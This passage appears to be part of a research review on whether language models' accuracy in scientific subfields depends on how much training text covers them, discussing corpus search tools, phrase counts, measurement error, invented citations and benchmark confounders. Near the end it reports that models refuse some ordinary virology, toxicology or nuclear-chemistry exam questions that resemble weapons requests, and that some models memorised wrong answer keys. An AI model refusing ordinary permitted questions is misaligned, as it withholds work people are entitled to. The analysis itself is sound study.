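SoftMatcha 2 partly solves this by also accepting words with similar meanings. It compares words by their vectors, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. This also produces false matches. In the Olympic search, "olympics silver medalist" scored as a closer match than "olympic gold medallist", although only the second means the same as the query. For a theta temperature, a similar error might be accepting a different solvent, for which the correct number is different. The tool also compares single words, so it does not connect "U.S." with "United States" or, presumably, "theta temperature" with "Θ".

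### Counting overlapping phrases

To measure the coverage of a whole passage, researchers can split it into n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of *n* words, and look up each one. Bao and colleagues used two such measures for their comparison of social science with other fields. If a passage has *M* n-grams and the corpus contains the *i*-th one *c*ᵢ times, then

hit rate = (number of n-grams with *c*ᵢ > 0) / *M*

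mean log count = (1/*M*) × Σ log₁₀(*c*ᵢ + 1)

Suppose a passage has five three-word sequences, which occur 0, 0, 9, 99 and 999 times in the corpus. The hit rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the mean log count, using log₁₀(count + 1), is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.2. The logarithm keeps one very common phrase from dominating the mean, and adding 1 gives a missing phrase a value of zero.

Bao and colleagues looked up sequences of three, four and five words in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, an open training corpus of roughly 3 trillion tokens. A phrase that occurs 100 times in the full corpus would occur an average of 0.33 times in a sample 300 times smaller, and about 72% of such phrases would not appear at all. The sample is large enough for studying common wording but too small to show whether a fact is rare in the full corpus or absent from it.

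Bao and colleagues also warn that everyday phrases distort both measures. A passage full of sequences like "the effect of" scores well whatever its subject. Counting only technical terms could reduce this problem, but someone has to decide which terms are technical.

### Ten fields in Dolma

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025), a study of how well models absorb new research, chose which terms to count automatically, with poor results. For each of ten fields, its developers collected the abstracts of 1,000 papers and took the 100 tokens that appeared least often, assuming these would be specialised. They then used infini-gram to count each token in Dolma and averaged the counts.

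| Field | Average occurrences (millions) | Some of the "specialised" tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.2 | lamps, trees, trash |
| Materials science | 40.0 | satin, stitch, believed |
| Psychology | 34.9 | Turkish, league, dancers |
| Medicine | 33.0 | website, divorce, chicken |
| Computer science | 33.0 | dairy, videos, camera |
| Environmental science | 32.9 | someone, wants, diamond |
| Biology | 30.6 | palm, Americans, slow |
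| Education | 27.5 | teeth, song, Messenger |
| Political science | 24.9 | oxygen, ultrasound, India |
| Agriculture and food | 20.9 | mango, cricket, Jerusalem |

A word that is rare in 1,000 abstracts is often off-topic, and many other entries in the lists are pieces of words, such as "uns" and "aturated". Averaging the raw counts makes the problem worse because one very common token can dominate the average. If 99 tokens occur 100,000 times each and one occurs 3 billion times, the average is about 30 million.

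We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well Dolma covers the fields from the twofold range in their counts. The study reports only a weak correlation between these counts and how well a model picked up claims from new papers. This is not evidence against the coverage hypothesis, because the counts are a poor measure of coverage and learning from new papers is a different task from answering questions about old ones.

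### Comparing word frequencies

A cruder measure ignores phrases altogether and compares how often each word occurs in the corpus and in the test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used the unigram cross-entropy,

UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is word *w*'s share of the words in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) is its share of the words in the corpus. It is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus.

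Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four web corpora, at three sizes from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters, and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, corpora with lower UCE tended to produce more accurate models. All four corpora contained nearly all of the benchmark vocabulary, so they differed in how often the words appeared.

The corpora also differ in quality and style, so this alone doesn't show that word frequencies matter. In a better test, Kim and colleagues took one corpus, FineWeb-Edu, and kept the 20% of documents that most improved the match with seven chosen benchmarks. They trained some models on 70 billion tokens from this subset and others on 70 billion tokens from a random sample. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, training on the subset instead of the random sample raised the average score on the seven benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%.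 On four other benchmarks, the average rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs.

The match between corpus and test has a real but modest effect. The benchmarks mostly cover common sense and school science. Kim and colleagues point out that UCE does not measure which facts appear together. A corpus could contain "polystyrene", "cyclohexane" and "temperature" in ideal proportions but never in the same sentence.

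Comparing subfields by UCE also requires subtracting the entropy of each test's word distribution, a measure of how varied its vocabulary is. UCE is the sum of that entropy and a term for the mismatch with the corpus. The entropy is constant when one benchmark is compared across several corpora, but it can differ between subfields because their question sets differ. If polymer questions have an entropy of 9 bits and a UCE of 11, and geochemistry questions have an entropy of 10 and a UCE of 11.5, geochemistry has the higher UCE but the smaller mismatch, 1.5 bits against 2 for polymers.

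### Searching by meaning

*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) addresses the synonym problem by having a language model suggest other terms before the search starts. The paper's example is "vicarious trauma", the harm that therapists and aid workers can suffer from other people's traumatic experiences, also called "secondary traumatic stress" and "compassion fatigue". The program then runs exact searches for combinations of all these terms and uses two small models to rank the documents by relevance.

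On 301 test queries whose relevant documents were known, searches with the original key terms found an average of 69.6% of those documents. Adding the suggested terms raised the average to 85.0%, but for the hardest tenth of the queries, the share found was still only 45%.

At 85% recall, the searches returned 3.8 million documents per query, but only about 228 of them were relevant. InfiniSearch therefore caps the number of documents it retrieves (about 25,000 per query in the tests) and ranks those, which works for finding good evidence but doesn't count the relevant documents. Even the top 20 can include irrelevant documents. One search about the symptoms of vicarious trauma returned a document about concussions because the model had generated "cognitive disruption" as a related term.

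A researcher could estimate how many documents in a corpus state a fact by reading a sample of the search matches, then correcting for false matches and missed documents. If a search returns 600 documents, and 40 of 100 sampled ones state the fact, then about 240 of the 600 do. If the search typically finds 85% of the documents that state the fact, the corpus contains about 240/0.85, or 282, of them.

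The method may still underestimate coverage of subfields with little training text. The language model may have learned less of their vocabulary, so it would generate fewer synonyms and the method would miss a larger share of their text.

### Sorting documents by topic

These methods all start from particular phrases, but volume is better measured by labelling every document by subject and adding up the tokens. To build WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues had a large language model label a sample of web pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to label all 200 billion tokens. Each page gets one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. The format labels are useful for measuring variety, but the topics are far too broad for subfields, since "Science & Technology" includes both mathematics and polymer physics. Essential AI (2025) labelled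 24 trillion tokens in a similar way for *Essential-Web v1.0* and added ratings of complexity and quality, which could help to separate technical papers from popular articles.

Wettig and colleagues suggest that their approach could also sort scientific papers into detailed subject areas. For a small subfield in a general web corpus, though, even an accurate classifier would return mostly false matches. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about polymer physics, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of those and wrongly labels 1% of the others. In a million documents, it would find 90 of the 100 real ones and add 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of the documents it labelled as polymer physics would be about polymer physics. Searching for key terms first and classifying only the matches would help a great deal.

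### Stand-ins for closed models

Researchers cannot make any of these counts for closed models such as GPT-5.5, so they use public numbers that they hope are related to the training text.

The simplest proxy for a subfield's coverage is the number of papers on it in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, or OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research in all fields. These counts measure how much researchers publish, not how much of it is in the training corpus. PubMed lists a paper even if only its abstract is free, so its counts don't show how many papers are freely available in full. Paper counts also leave out books. In the corpus that *Data Darwinism* describes, physics and engineering are almost the same size, but counting only papers would make physics look 50% larger.

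Citations are more closely related to exposure, because when many papers cite a result, many also restate it. Still, citations only loosely predicted which computer scientists the models in Li's study recognised.

Document frequency in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, is the closest of the three to actual training text. It is the number of crawled pages that contain a term. Anyone can look up a related figure, the number of times a string occurs, in the 2025 crawls that Xu and colleagues indexed. But developers discard most of what they crawl. In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, basic filters and deduplication cut 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. If such filters drop pages of tables and formulas more often than ordinary prose, document frequency will overstate the coverage of technical subfields. The archive also leaves out books and any papers that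 a developer adds from other sources.

Testing whether a stand-in such as Wikipedia pageviews reflects a corpus's coverage requires an open corpus. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names and aliases of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo 3 models. The average rank correlation between these counts and Wikipedia pageviews was 0.755, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

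The sample exaggerates the correlation between pageviews and name frequency. For each type, the team drew 5,000 names and kept only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent, two groups that almost any measure of fame can tell apart. The correlation was 0.41 within the frequent group and 0.10 within the rare group, so pageviews are nearly useless for ranking rare names against each other. A narrow range of counts also lowers a correlation, which may explain part of the drop. These results are for pageviews and names, and paper counts for subfields could do better or worse.

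Asking the model itself which of two names was more popular worked slightly better. The larger OLMo model's answers produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts overall and 0.31 among the rare names. Researchers could also do this with a closed model. But using a model's popularity judgments to predict its accuracy is partly circular, since both depend on the same stored information.

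### What counting errors do to the result

Errors in the counts don't just add noise to a chart of accuracy against coverage. They also make its slope too shallow. Let *t* be the true log₁₀ count for a subfield and *x* = *t* + *e* the measured one, where *e* is a random error unrelated to *t* or to accuracy. If accuracy rises by *β* points per unit of *t*, a straight-line fit against *x* has an expected slope of

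*β* × var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*)).

The fraction is the reliability of the count, which is the share of its variance that comes from true differences rather than error. If the true log counts have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A true slope of 10 points per tenfold increase then appears as 8 points.

An error of 0.5 on this scale means a typical count is too high or too low by a factor of about 3. That is optimistic for a string search, given how much a single letter changed the Olympic count.

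Measurement error distorts the slope much more when the subfields have similar coverage. If their true log counts have a standard deviation of 0.3, so they typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the same error gives a reliability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.26. The slope of 10 would appear as 2.6, and a researcher could easily conclude that coverage hardly matters. In the table of disciplines, coverage of the physical sciences, computer science and engineering varies even less than this.

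This formula divides by the reliability, which corrects only for random errors, but the errors of a string search often aren't random. Suppose the facts in two subfields have the same average exposure of 100 statements, and a model scores 60% in both. If researchers in one subfield write their results mostly in symbols, and the search finds 10 of the 100 statements there but 50 in the other, the measured counts differ fivefold even though the accuracy is the same. The opposite bias could produce a slope where there is none.

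Averaging two counting methods also reduces random error. If each has an error of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the average has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.89, and the slope of 10 appears as 8.9. Two exact-string searches would have related errors, because both would miss the paper that gives the theta temperature in kelvin.

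## Differences in accuracy between subfields and what could explain them

Language models answer questions about some scientific topics much less accurately than others, and the topics they do worse on are often ones that researchers have written little about. This fits the hypothesis that models are less accurate on topics with less training data. But the studies that report these gaps rarely measure how much text on each topic a training corpus contains. Most use a proxy, such as the number of papers on the topic, and the topics they compare also differ in ways unrelated to coverage.

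### Genes with and without proper names

Human genes make a good test case because some have huge literatures and others have almost none. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used public databases to generate more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 genes, and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. The questions cover facts such as a gene's full name or chromosome. Models were substantially more accurate about genes with standard symbols than about genes whose symbols begin with "LOC", which are predicted genes that have no standard symbol yet and typically have few papers in PubMed. This was true of all three kinds of single-choice question the team compared.

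The fact-level version predicts this lead for well-studied genes, which presumably appear more often in training text. But their names are also more helpful. The symbol INSR stands for "insulin receptor", and a model could pick that answer from a list of options without ever having read about the gene. A symbol made of "LOC" and a string of digits gives no such hint. Huang and colleagues mention both explanations but don't separate them. Location questions are less affected by name cues, because nothing in the letters INSR suggests chromosome 19. If well-studied genes kept their full lead on those questions, name cues could not be the reason for it.

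Further training on biomedical papers did not raise one model's average score on gene questions, which suggests that thin coverage is not the whole problem. The developers of BioMistral-7B took Mistral-7B, a general model, and trained it further on papers from PubMed Central. BioMistral scored 33.6 out of 100 across eight kinds of gene question, and Mistral-7B scored 34.0. Scores on individual kinds of question changed much more, in both directions. BioMistral was better at summarising what a gene does (37 against 26) and at describing where in the body it is active (21 against 8), but much worse at picking its full name (32 against 51).

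MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, trails its parent by about 3 points (44.9 against 47.8) on the seven tasks for which both models have scores. The gap between their overall averages is larger, 41.3 against 47.8, because MedGemma's average includes one of the hardest tasks, for which Gemma has no score.

Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured details needed to answer their questions. Another of their results supports this. When they put abstracts about a gene into the prompt, models found fewer of its correct terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions, and made up more false ones. If abstracts in the prompt don't help, training on more of them might not help either. Further training can also overwrite what a small model had learned, which could explain the losses on full names.

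The biomedical models are evidence against a crude form of the subfield-level explanation, in which any extra text from a field improves accuracy on any question about it. They provide little evidence about the fact-level explanation, in which accuracy depends on how often the training text states the facts in the questions, because nobody counted this for the extra text.

### Invented references

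References are a convenient test of a model's memory because anyone can check whether a paper exists. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser prompted ten models on about a hundred topics in four fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three bibliographic databases. By his count, the models fabricated 26.6% of their references in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

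Naser attributes the order of the subfields to training-data coverage. AI researchers post their papers and blog articles for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. He infers this explanation from indirect evidence, as he didn't measure any training corpus. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of verified references were to open-access papers, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. The median verified paper had hundreds of citations, and for the best models over a thousand, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Models evidently recall papers that are free to read and often cited.

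The size of the gap between fields is much less certain, for four reasons:

- **Strict matching.** A reference counted as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100 on a match of title, authors and year. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references from that band, it found 71 of them. Counting the whole band as real cuts the overall fabrication rate from 42% to 17%. If the near misses were spread evenly across fields, AI would drop to about 11% and structural engineering to about 21%.
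- **Mixed prompts.** Some prompts asked models to recall papers, and others asked them to choose from a list. Models fabricated 74% of references when asked for recent papers and 55% when asked for classic ones. The rates for all four fields are below both figures, so they seem to include references that models copied from a list, which hardly tests memory.
- **Uneven databases.** One of the three databases is especially strong in computer science and biomedicine. A genuine engineering paper that none of them lists counts as an invention.
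- **Uneven topics.** "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" has a handful of papers that everyone cites. "Fatigue life prediction in welded steel connections" may not.

The last point matters because a model can recall only a limited number of papers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected 108,000 references from nine models, all on computer science topics. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got every detail right in 4.3% of references when asked for five at a time, and in 2.9% when asked for fifteen. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. Naser's recall prompts asked for at least eight papers, which is harder on a topic with three famous papers than on one with thirty.

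Chen and colleagues also found large differences in recall between models that started from the same pretraining. Of the references Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced, 8.0% were fully correct, compared with 3.0% for a version post-trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter versions, the share of correct titles fell from 29% to 11%. Post-training alone can therefore change recall by as much as the gap between two of Naser's fields. Recall could also differ between fields if developers include more post-training examples from AI than from structural engineering.

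A comparison within one field avoids some of these problems. Naser reports that Linardon and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Both topics belong to mental health research, so databases and publishing habits should differ much less between them than between AI and structural engineering. This is better evidence for an effect of coverage than the ranking of the four fields, although nobody counted the training text in either case.

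### Famous, obscure and new papers

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on references for 931 papers. They gave the models each paper's title and authors, let them search the web, and checked up to nine details of each resulting reference. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were published after the models' training cutoffs.

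Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this as the models relying on memory even when they can search. That is plausible for the first drop, though famous papers are also easier to find online. Much of the second drop comes from the search engines. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026. Its training cutoff was October 2024, so it had no memory of either group, and the newer papers were probably harder to find. The drop from highly cited to new papers was 39 points for Claude and only 10 for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini has the better search tool.

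The ranking of fields is different here as well. Materials science and quantum computing came first with 86.8%, followed by AI with 83.1% and medicine with 77.7%. If total text set the order, medicine should have come first, because it has by far the most text in the corpus that *Data Darwinism* describes. It was weakest on details such as volume, issue and page numbers, which differ between medical databases.

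A training cutoff matters much less when a question asks about ideas. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked models multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would make each one possible. GPT-5.4 chose correctly for 79% of advances after its cutoff and 83% of those before it. For the other three models with advances on both sides of their cutoffs, the difference was between 3 and 6 percentage points.

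A model that understands a field can often guess which approach will work, but it can't guess a page number. Another possible explanation is that papers published shortly before the cutoff had little time to be repeated elsewhere, so the models may have had almost as little exposure to many of the "before" advances as to the later ones.

### Social science, well covered and poorly rated

The main counterexample to the subfield-level version comes from social science. Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses about research puzzles from recent preprints in four fields. The preprints' authors each rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The social science hypotheses got the lowest ratings on all three, although the differences between fields were small.

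Thin coverage would be a natural explanation, but the team's phrase counts don't support it. These are the shares of phrases from the models' inputs that occur in the Dolma sample, for 100 papers per field:

| Field | Three-word phrases found | Five-word phrases found |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 72.2% | 18.2% |
| Social science | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Biology | 66.0% | 15.5% |
| Chemistry | 64.9% | 14.4% |

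Chemistry has the least familiar wording of the four, and its hypotheses still got better ratings than those in social science.

Bao and colleagues think the reason is that social scientists work with competing theories. An economist may explain a pattern by incentives, a sociologist by institutions and a psychologist by habits of thought, so a hypothesis that seems sensible in one tradition may not convince a scientist from another. Raters gave the models' social science ideas the lowest probability of being true of any field. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that the ideas were obvious, because raters would have judged obvious ideas likely to be true.

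This is a useful warning, but it isn't strong evidence about factual accuracy. Hypotheses can't be checked against an answer key, and ratings depend partly on the rater. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that scientists in different fields use the scale in the same way. A model could know the facts of social science very well and still propose hypotheses that social scientists dislike.

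The coverage check is weak too, because everyday phrases inflate it and social scientists probably use more of them than chemists do. If those phrases explain social science's lead, the lead should shrink as the phrases get longer and more specific, and it does. Its lead over biology is 5.4 points for three-word phrases but 0.8 points for five-word phrases. With only 100 papers per field, a gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The check shows only that the wording of social science isn't unusually rare in Dolma.

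### What fifty questions can show

These comparisons all involve whole fields or large groups of facts, but the hypothesis is about subfields. The best-known source of subfield scores is *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an exam of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subfields, with at least 50 questions in each and nearly ten options per question. With so few questions per subfield, much of a ranking of a model's 285 scores would be noise, so comparing that ranking with coverage would be unreliable.

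Suppose a model answers 30 of a subfield's 50 questions correctly. Its score is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 46% to 74%. That treats the 50 questions as a random sample of everything an examiner might have asked. If several come from the same textbook chapter, the real uncertainty is larger.

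If a model's true accuracy is 60% in two subfields with 50 questions each, the standard error of the difference between its scores is 9.8 points. The scores would have to differ by about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance, and that threshold applies only to two subfields chosen in advance. Larger gaps are likely in a ranking of all 285 subfields. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 60% in every subfield and each had 50 questions, we would still expect the best subfield to score around 80% and the worst around 40%.

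Narrowing the confidence interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 370 questions per subfield, or roughly 105,000 in total, four times as many as SuperGPQA has. Many small subfields probably don't have enough experts with the time to write that many questions.

Whole disciplines have more questions than subfields, so their scores are steadier, but the gaps between them depend heavily on the model. Du and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Both got 62% in science, but in history o1 got 61% and o3-mini (at its highest reasoning setting) got 37%. With 674 history questions, the 24-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

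Du and colleagues suspect that the science and engineering questions leaked into the training data of the newer, smaller models, which did worse than o1 in almost every other discipline. Another possibility is that o3-mini stores fewer facts because it is smaller, which may lower its accuracy most on questions where reasoning can't make up for missing facts. o3-mini has a large gap between science and history and o1 has none, so the gap doesn't depend only on how much has been written about each subject.

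### Questions that models failed

Many test-makers remove questions that current models can answer, because an easy test doesn't distinguish between models. Du and colleagues removed easy questions in this way. The practice makes sense for comparing models, but it can make a comparison of subfields unreliable.

Suppose examiners write 1,000 questions in polymer physics and 1,000 in geochemistry, and the models they test correctly answer 800 of the polymer physics questions and 400 of the geochemistry questions. If the examiners keep only the questions the models got wrong, 200 in polymer physics and 600 in geochemistry, those models will score zero in both subfields, and the results will no longer show the 40-point difference in accuracy.

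A later model correctly answers every question the old ones did, plus 50 more in polymer physics and 350 more in geochemistry. It would get 85% in polymer physics and 75% in geochemistry on the original questions. On the questions the examiners kept, it gets 25% in polymer physics (50 of 200) and 58% in geochemistry (350 of 600), so geochemistry looks like its much stronger subfield even though it is the weaker one on the original questions.

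The best-known test of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. Its makers kept questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so differences between its subjects partly reflect what those models got wrong. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%, so any gaps between subjects were between very low scores.

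Those early scores are also badly out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so the score doesn't show what the model knows without them. Using this exam to test coverage today would require running current models on it again, subject by subject, without tools.

### Difficulty, wrong answer keys and refusals

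Subfields also differ in how hard their questions are. In *SuperGPQA*, 43% of the science questions are labeled "hard", compared with 1.4% in agronomy and 0.4% in history. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Across the whole exam, it got 45% of easy questions right, 38% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. The "expected" column is the score it would get in each discipline if its accuracy depended only on the difficulty label.

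| Discipline | Hard questions | Questions that need calculation | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 42.8% | 66.3% | 31.3% | 34.2% |
| Engineering | 31.1% | 55.4% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| Medicine | 7.9% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| Agronomy | 1.4% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 36.1% |
| History | 0.4% | 1.0% | 42.8% | 26.4% |

Given the difficulty of the questions, the model scores 3 points higher than expected in science and 5 points lower in agronomy, although its raw scores in the two are about equal. Thin training-data coverage would fit the agronomy result, but it is a poor explanation for the 16-point shortfall in history, since people write an enormous amount about history. The three disciplines below expectation are also the ones with almost no calculation. Their questions mostly require specific facts, and a fairly small model can store only a limited number of these.

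The difficulty labels are a weak control because annotators based them partly on how often models answered correctly. If models miss a question because the fact is rare in the training data, annotators may label it "hard", and correcting for difficulty would then remove some of the effect of coverage.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model's accuracy appear to differ between subfields. Du and colleagues found that even supposedly verified answers on exercise websites were often unreliable, and spent a lot of time and money correcting them. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in each of two subfields, but 2% of the keys are wrong in one and 15% in the other, it will score about 78% and 68%. Small subfields have fewer people who could spot a wrong key, so they may well have a higher error rate.

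Wrong answer keys can also raise a model's score. The team noticed that several strong models gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty explanations, and concluded that the models had probably memorised them. If a wrong key is left in a test, a model that memorised the wrong answer gets credit for it. More training text about a subfield would then raise scores without improving the model's knowledge.

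Refusals lower scores in a few subfields, even when the model knows the answers. Developers train models to decline requests that could help somebody make a weapon, and some ordinary exam questions in virology, toxicology or nuclear chemistry look like such requests. A model that knows 80% of the answers but declines a fifth of the questions, whether or not it knows the answer, scores 64%. The low score could be mistaken for a sign of thin training-data coverage, even in virology, where text is plentiful. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

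### Which way each confounder pushes

If one of these differences is unrelated to coverage, it only adds scatter to a chart of accuracy against coverage, but if it is more common in well-covered or thinly covered subfields, it biases the result. The direction of the bias depends on which group it is more common in.

| Confounder | Effect on scores | Likely effect on the link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
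| Name cues | Higher where names describe the thing | Exaggerates it, because well-studied things get descriptive names |
| Gaps in reference databases | Lower where databases miss genuine papers | Exaggerates it, if the same papers are missing from training text |
| Post-training examples | Higher where developers supply more | Exaggerates it, if developers favour popular subfields |
| Leaked test questions | Higher where exercises are online | Exaggerates it |
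| Wrong answer keys | Usually lower | Exaggerates it, if small subfields have more errors |
| Hard questions | Lower | Hides it, if examiners write harder questions for well-covered subfields |
| Selection of failed questions | Lower where models used to do well | Hides or reverses it |
| Refusals | Lower on hazardous topics | Hides it, if those topics are well covered |
| Share of calculation questions | Higher for models that reason well | Either |

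The confounders that exaggerate the link between coverage and accuracy are strongest in studies that compare well-known items with obscure ones, such as those on genes and references. The confounders that hide the link are strongest in exams, whose makers adjust difficulty and drop questions that models answer easily. This helps explain why the first kind of study tends to find large gaps in the expected direction, while the discipline scores in SuperGPQA don't follow coverage in any simple way. The true effect could lie anywhere between what these two kinds of evidence suggest, and more scores of either kind wouldn't locate it.

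## Whether reasoning can make up for missing knowledge

Premise 3, that answering specialist questions requires facts a model has read, weakens as models get better at working out answers. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, now solve research-level physics calculations and prove previously unproved theorems. But extra reasoning helps little with obscure facts. How much reasoning helps in a subfield depends on how much of that subfield's knowledge a model can derive.

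### Recall, reasoning and four hard cases

A model answers by recall if it stored the answer during training and retrieves it. It answers by reasoning if it did not store the answer but derives it from the question and other things it stored. What the model writes before its answer does not determine which of these it did, because it can write a page of working and then give a remembered number, or calculate internally and reply with one word.

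Suppose an examiner changes the earlier chain-length question so that one sample's chains are 7.3 times as long as the other's. The model recalls the square-root law and calculates √7.3, or about 2.7. The calculation counts as reasoning because the model had no stored answer for 7.3. Most specialist answers mix recall and reasoning, so it makes sense to apply the definitions to each step.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more strictly, as a search in which each next step, and the decision to stop, depend on the intermediate results. A model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may need such a search to solve the fourth. After 10,000 problems, it can solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern, which the paper calls comprehension. By this definition, the chain-length answer might not count as reasoning. The looser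 definition is better suited to the coverage question, which is whether the answer had to be in the training text.

Some facts can be worked out from two others. For example, a model that has read only that the theta temperature of polystyrene in cyclohexane is 34.5 °C can add 273.15 to get 307.65 K, but it still has to recall the Celsius figure.

A correct guess from a name, such as matching the gene symbol INSR to "insulin receptor", also counts as reasoning. The model had not stored the answer, but it had learned that gene symbols tend to abbreviate gene names. This kind of reasoning works only where names are informative, so a reasoned answer is not necessarily reliable.

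The hardest case is a result that the model has stored and also derives. It counts as recall under the definitions, even if the model did every step and would have succeeded without the stored answer. For the coverage question, the useful test is whether the model would still have been right if the answer had never appeared in its training text, and a single score cannot show that.

### Physics problems without published answers

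The best evidence that reasoning can make up for poor training-data coverage comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems from specialists who had worked out the answers but not published them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many are variations on a published calculation. One, about black holes, adapts a paper on a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, which means changing the equations and solving the new ones numerically. This took a physicist who co-wrote the original paper about a day.

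GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model running as an agent, got the final answer right on 49 of the 50 problems with web search and on 46 without it. The team had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the error turned out to be in the expert's solution.

Progress has been quick. Twenty months earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the best models of the time left its research-level problems "mostly unsolved". The two sets of problems are different, but Chandra and colleagues judge theirs to be more advanced on average. Physicists were posting their papers on arXiv long before 2025, so a jump in coverage is unlikely to explain the improvement. Better reasoning, larger models and better tools are more plausible explanations. This counts against the strong claim that coverage alone predicts accuracy.

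Mathematics is an even clearer case, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents solved important open problems in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

But the physics results also depend on coverage. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, which the team usually left out of the prompt, and some use notation that a human would have to look up in a particular paper. The agents did nearly as well without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This is reasonable, although an agent could also rederive some of the formulas. Astra solved three problems only with search and none only without it. If search had no effect, all three would still be solved under the same condition one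 time in four, so this small gap could be chance.

Theoretical physics is a poor test of what reasoning can do in a thinly covered subfield, because its literature is free online and the models seem to know it well. The results do show that having the right text is not enough to solve a problem. Two weaker agents with web access applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged to the four-dimensional problem. One of them, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with search and 26 without it.

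### Measured values, names and conventions

Chandra and colleagues added values to the prompts so that the answers would be numbers a program could check, rather than symbolic expressions. In a problem about axions (hypothetical particles) turning into light inside a solid, the prompt gives the strength of the interaction, the solid's refractive index and a characteristic frequency, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about a real material. If the prompt had named a material without giving its properties, the agent would have had to recall or look up the numbers, and the problem would have tested coverage as well as calculation.

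Many specialist questions ask for values that come from measurement, such as a mineral's melting point in geochemistry, a lethal dose in toxicology or a theta temperature in polymer physics. A mathematical proof, in contrast, needs only definitions and results that the prover can establish along the way, so a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will do in subfields built on measurement.

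Reasoning helps even less with names, because a model cannot deduce the name that a discoverer happened to choose. Conventions cause a subtler problem. Polymer physicists describe a chain's stiffness by its persistence length or by its Kuhn length, which is twice as long in the standard model of a stiff chain. A model that reasons perfectly but picks the wrong convention will be off by a factor of two. Two of the *TheoPhysEval* prompts left such a choice open, and the team accepted the answers that followed from each convention the agents used, some of which a single answer key would have marked wrong.

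### When the fact is missing

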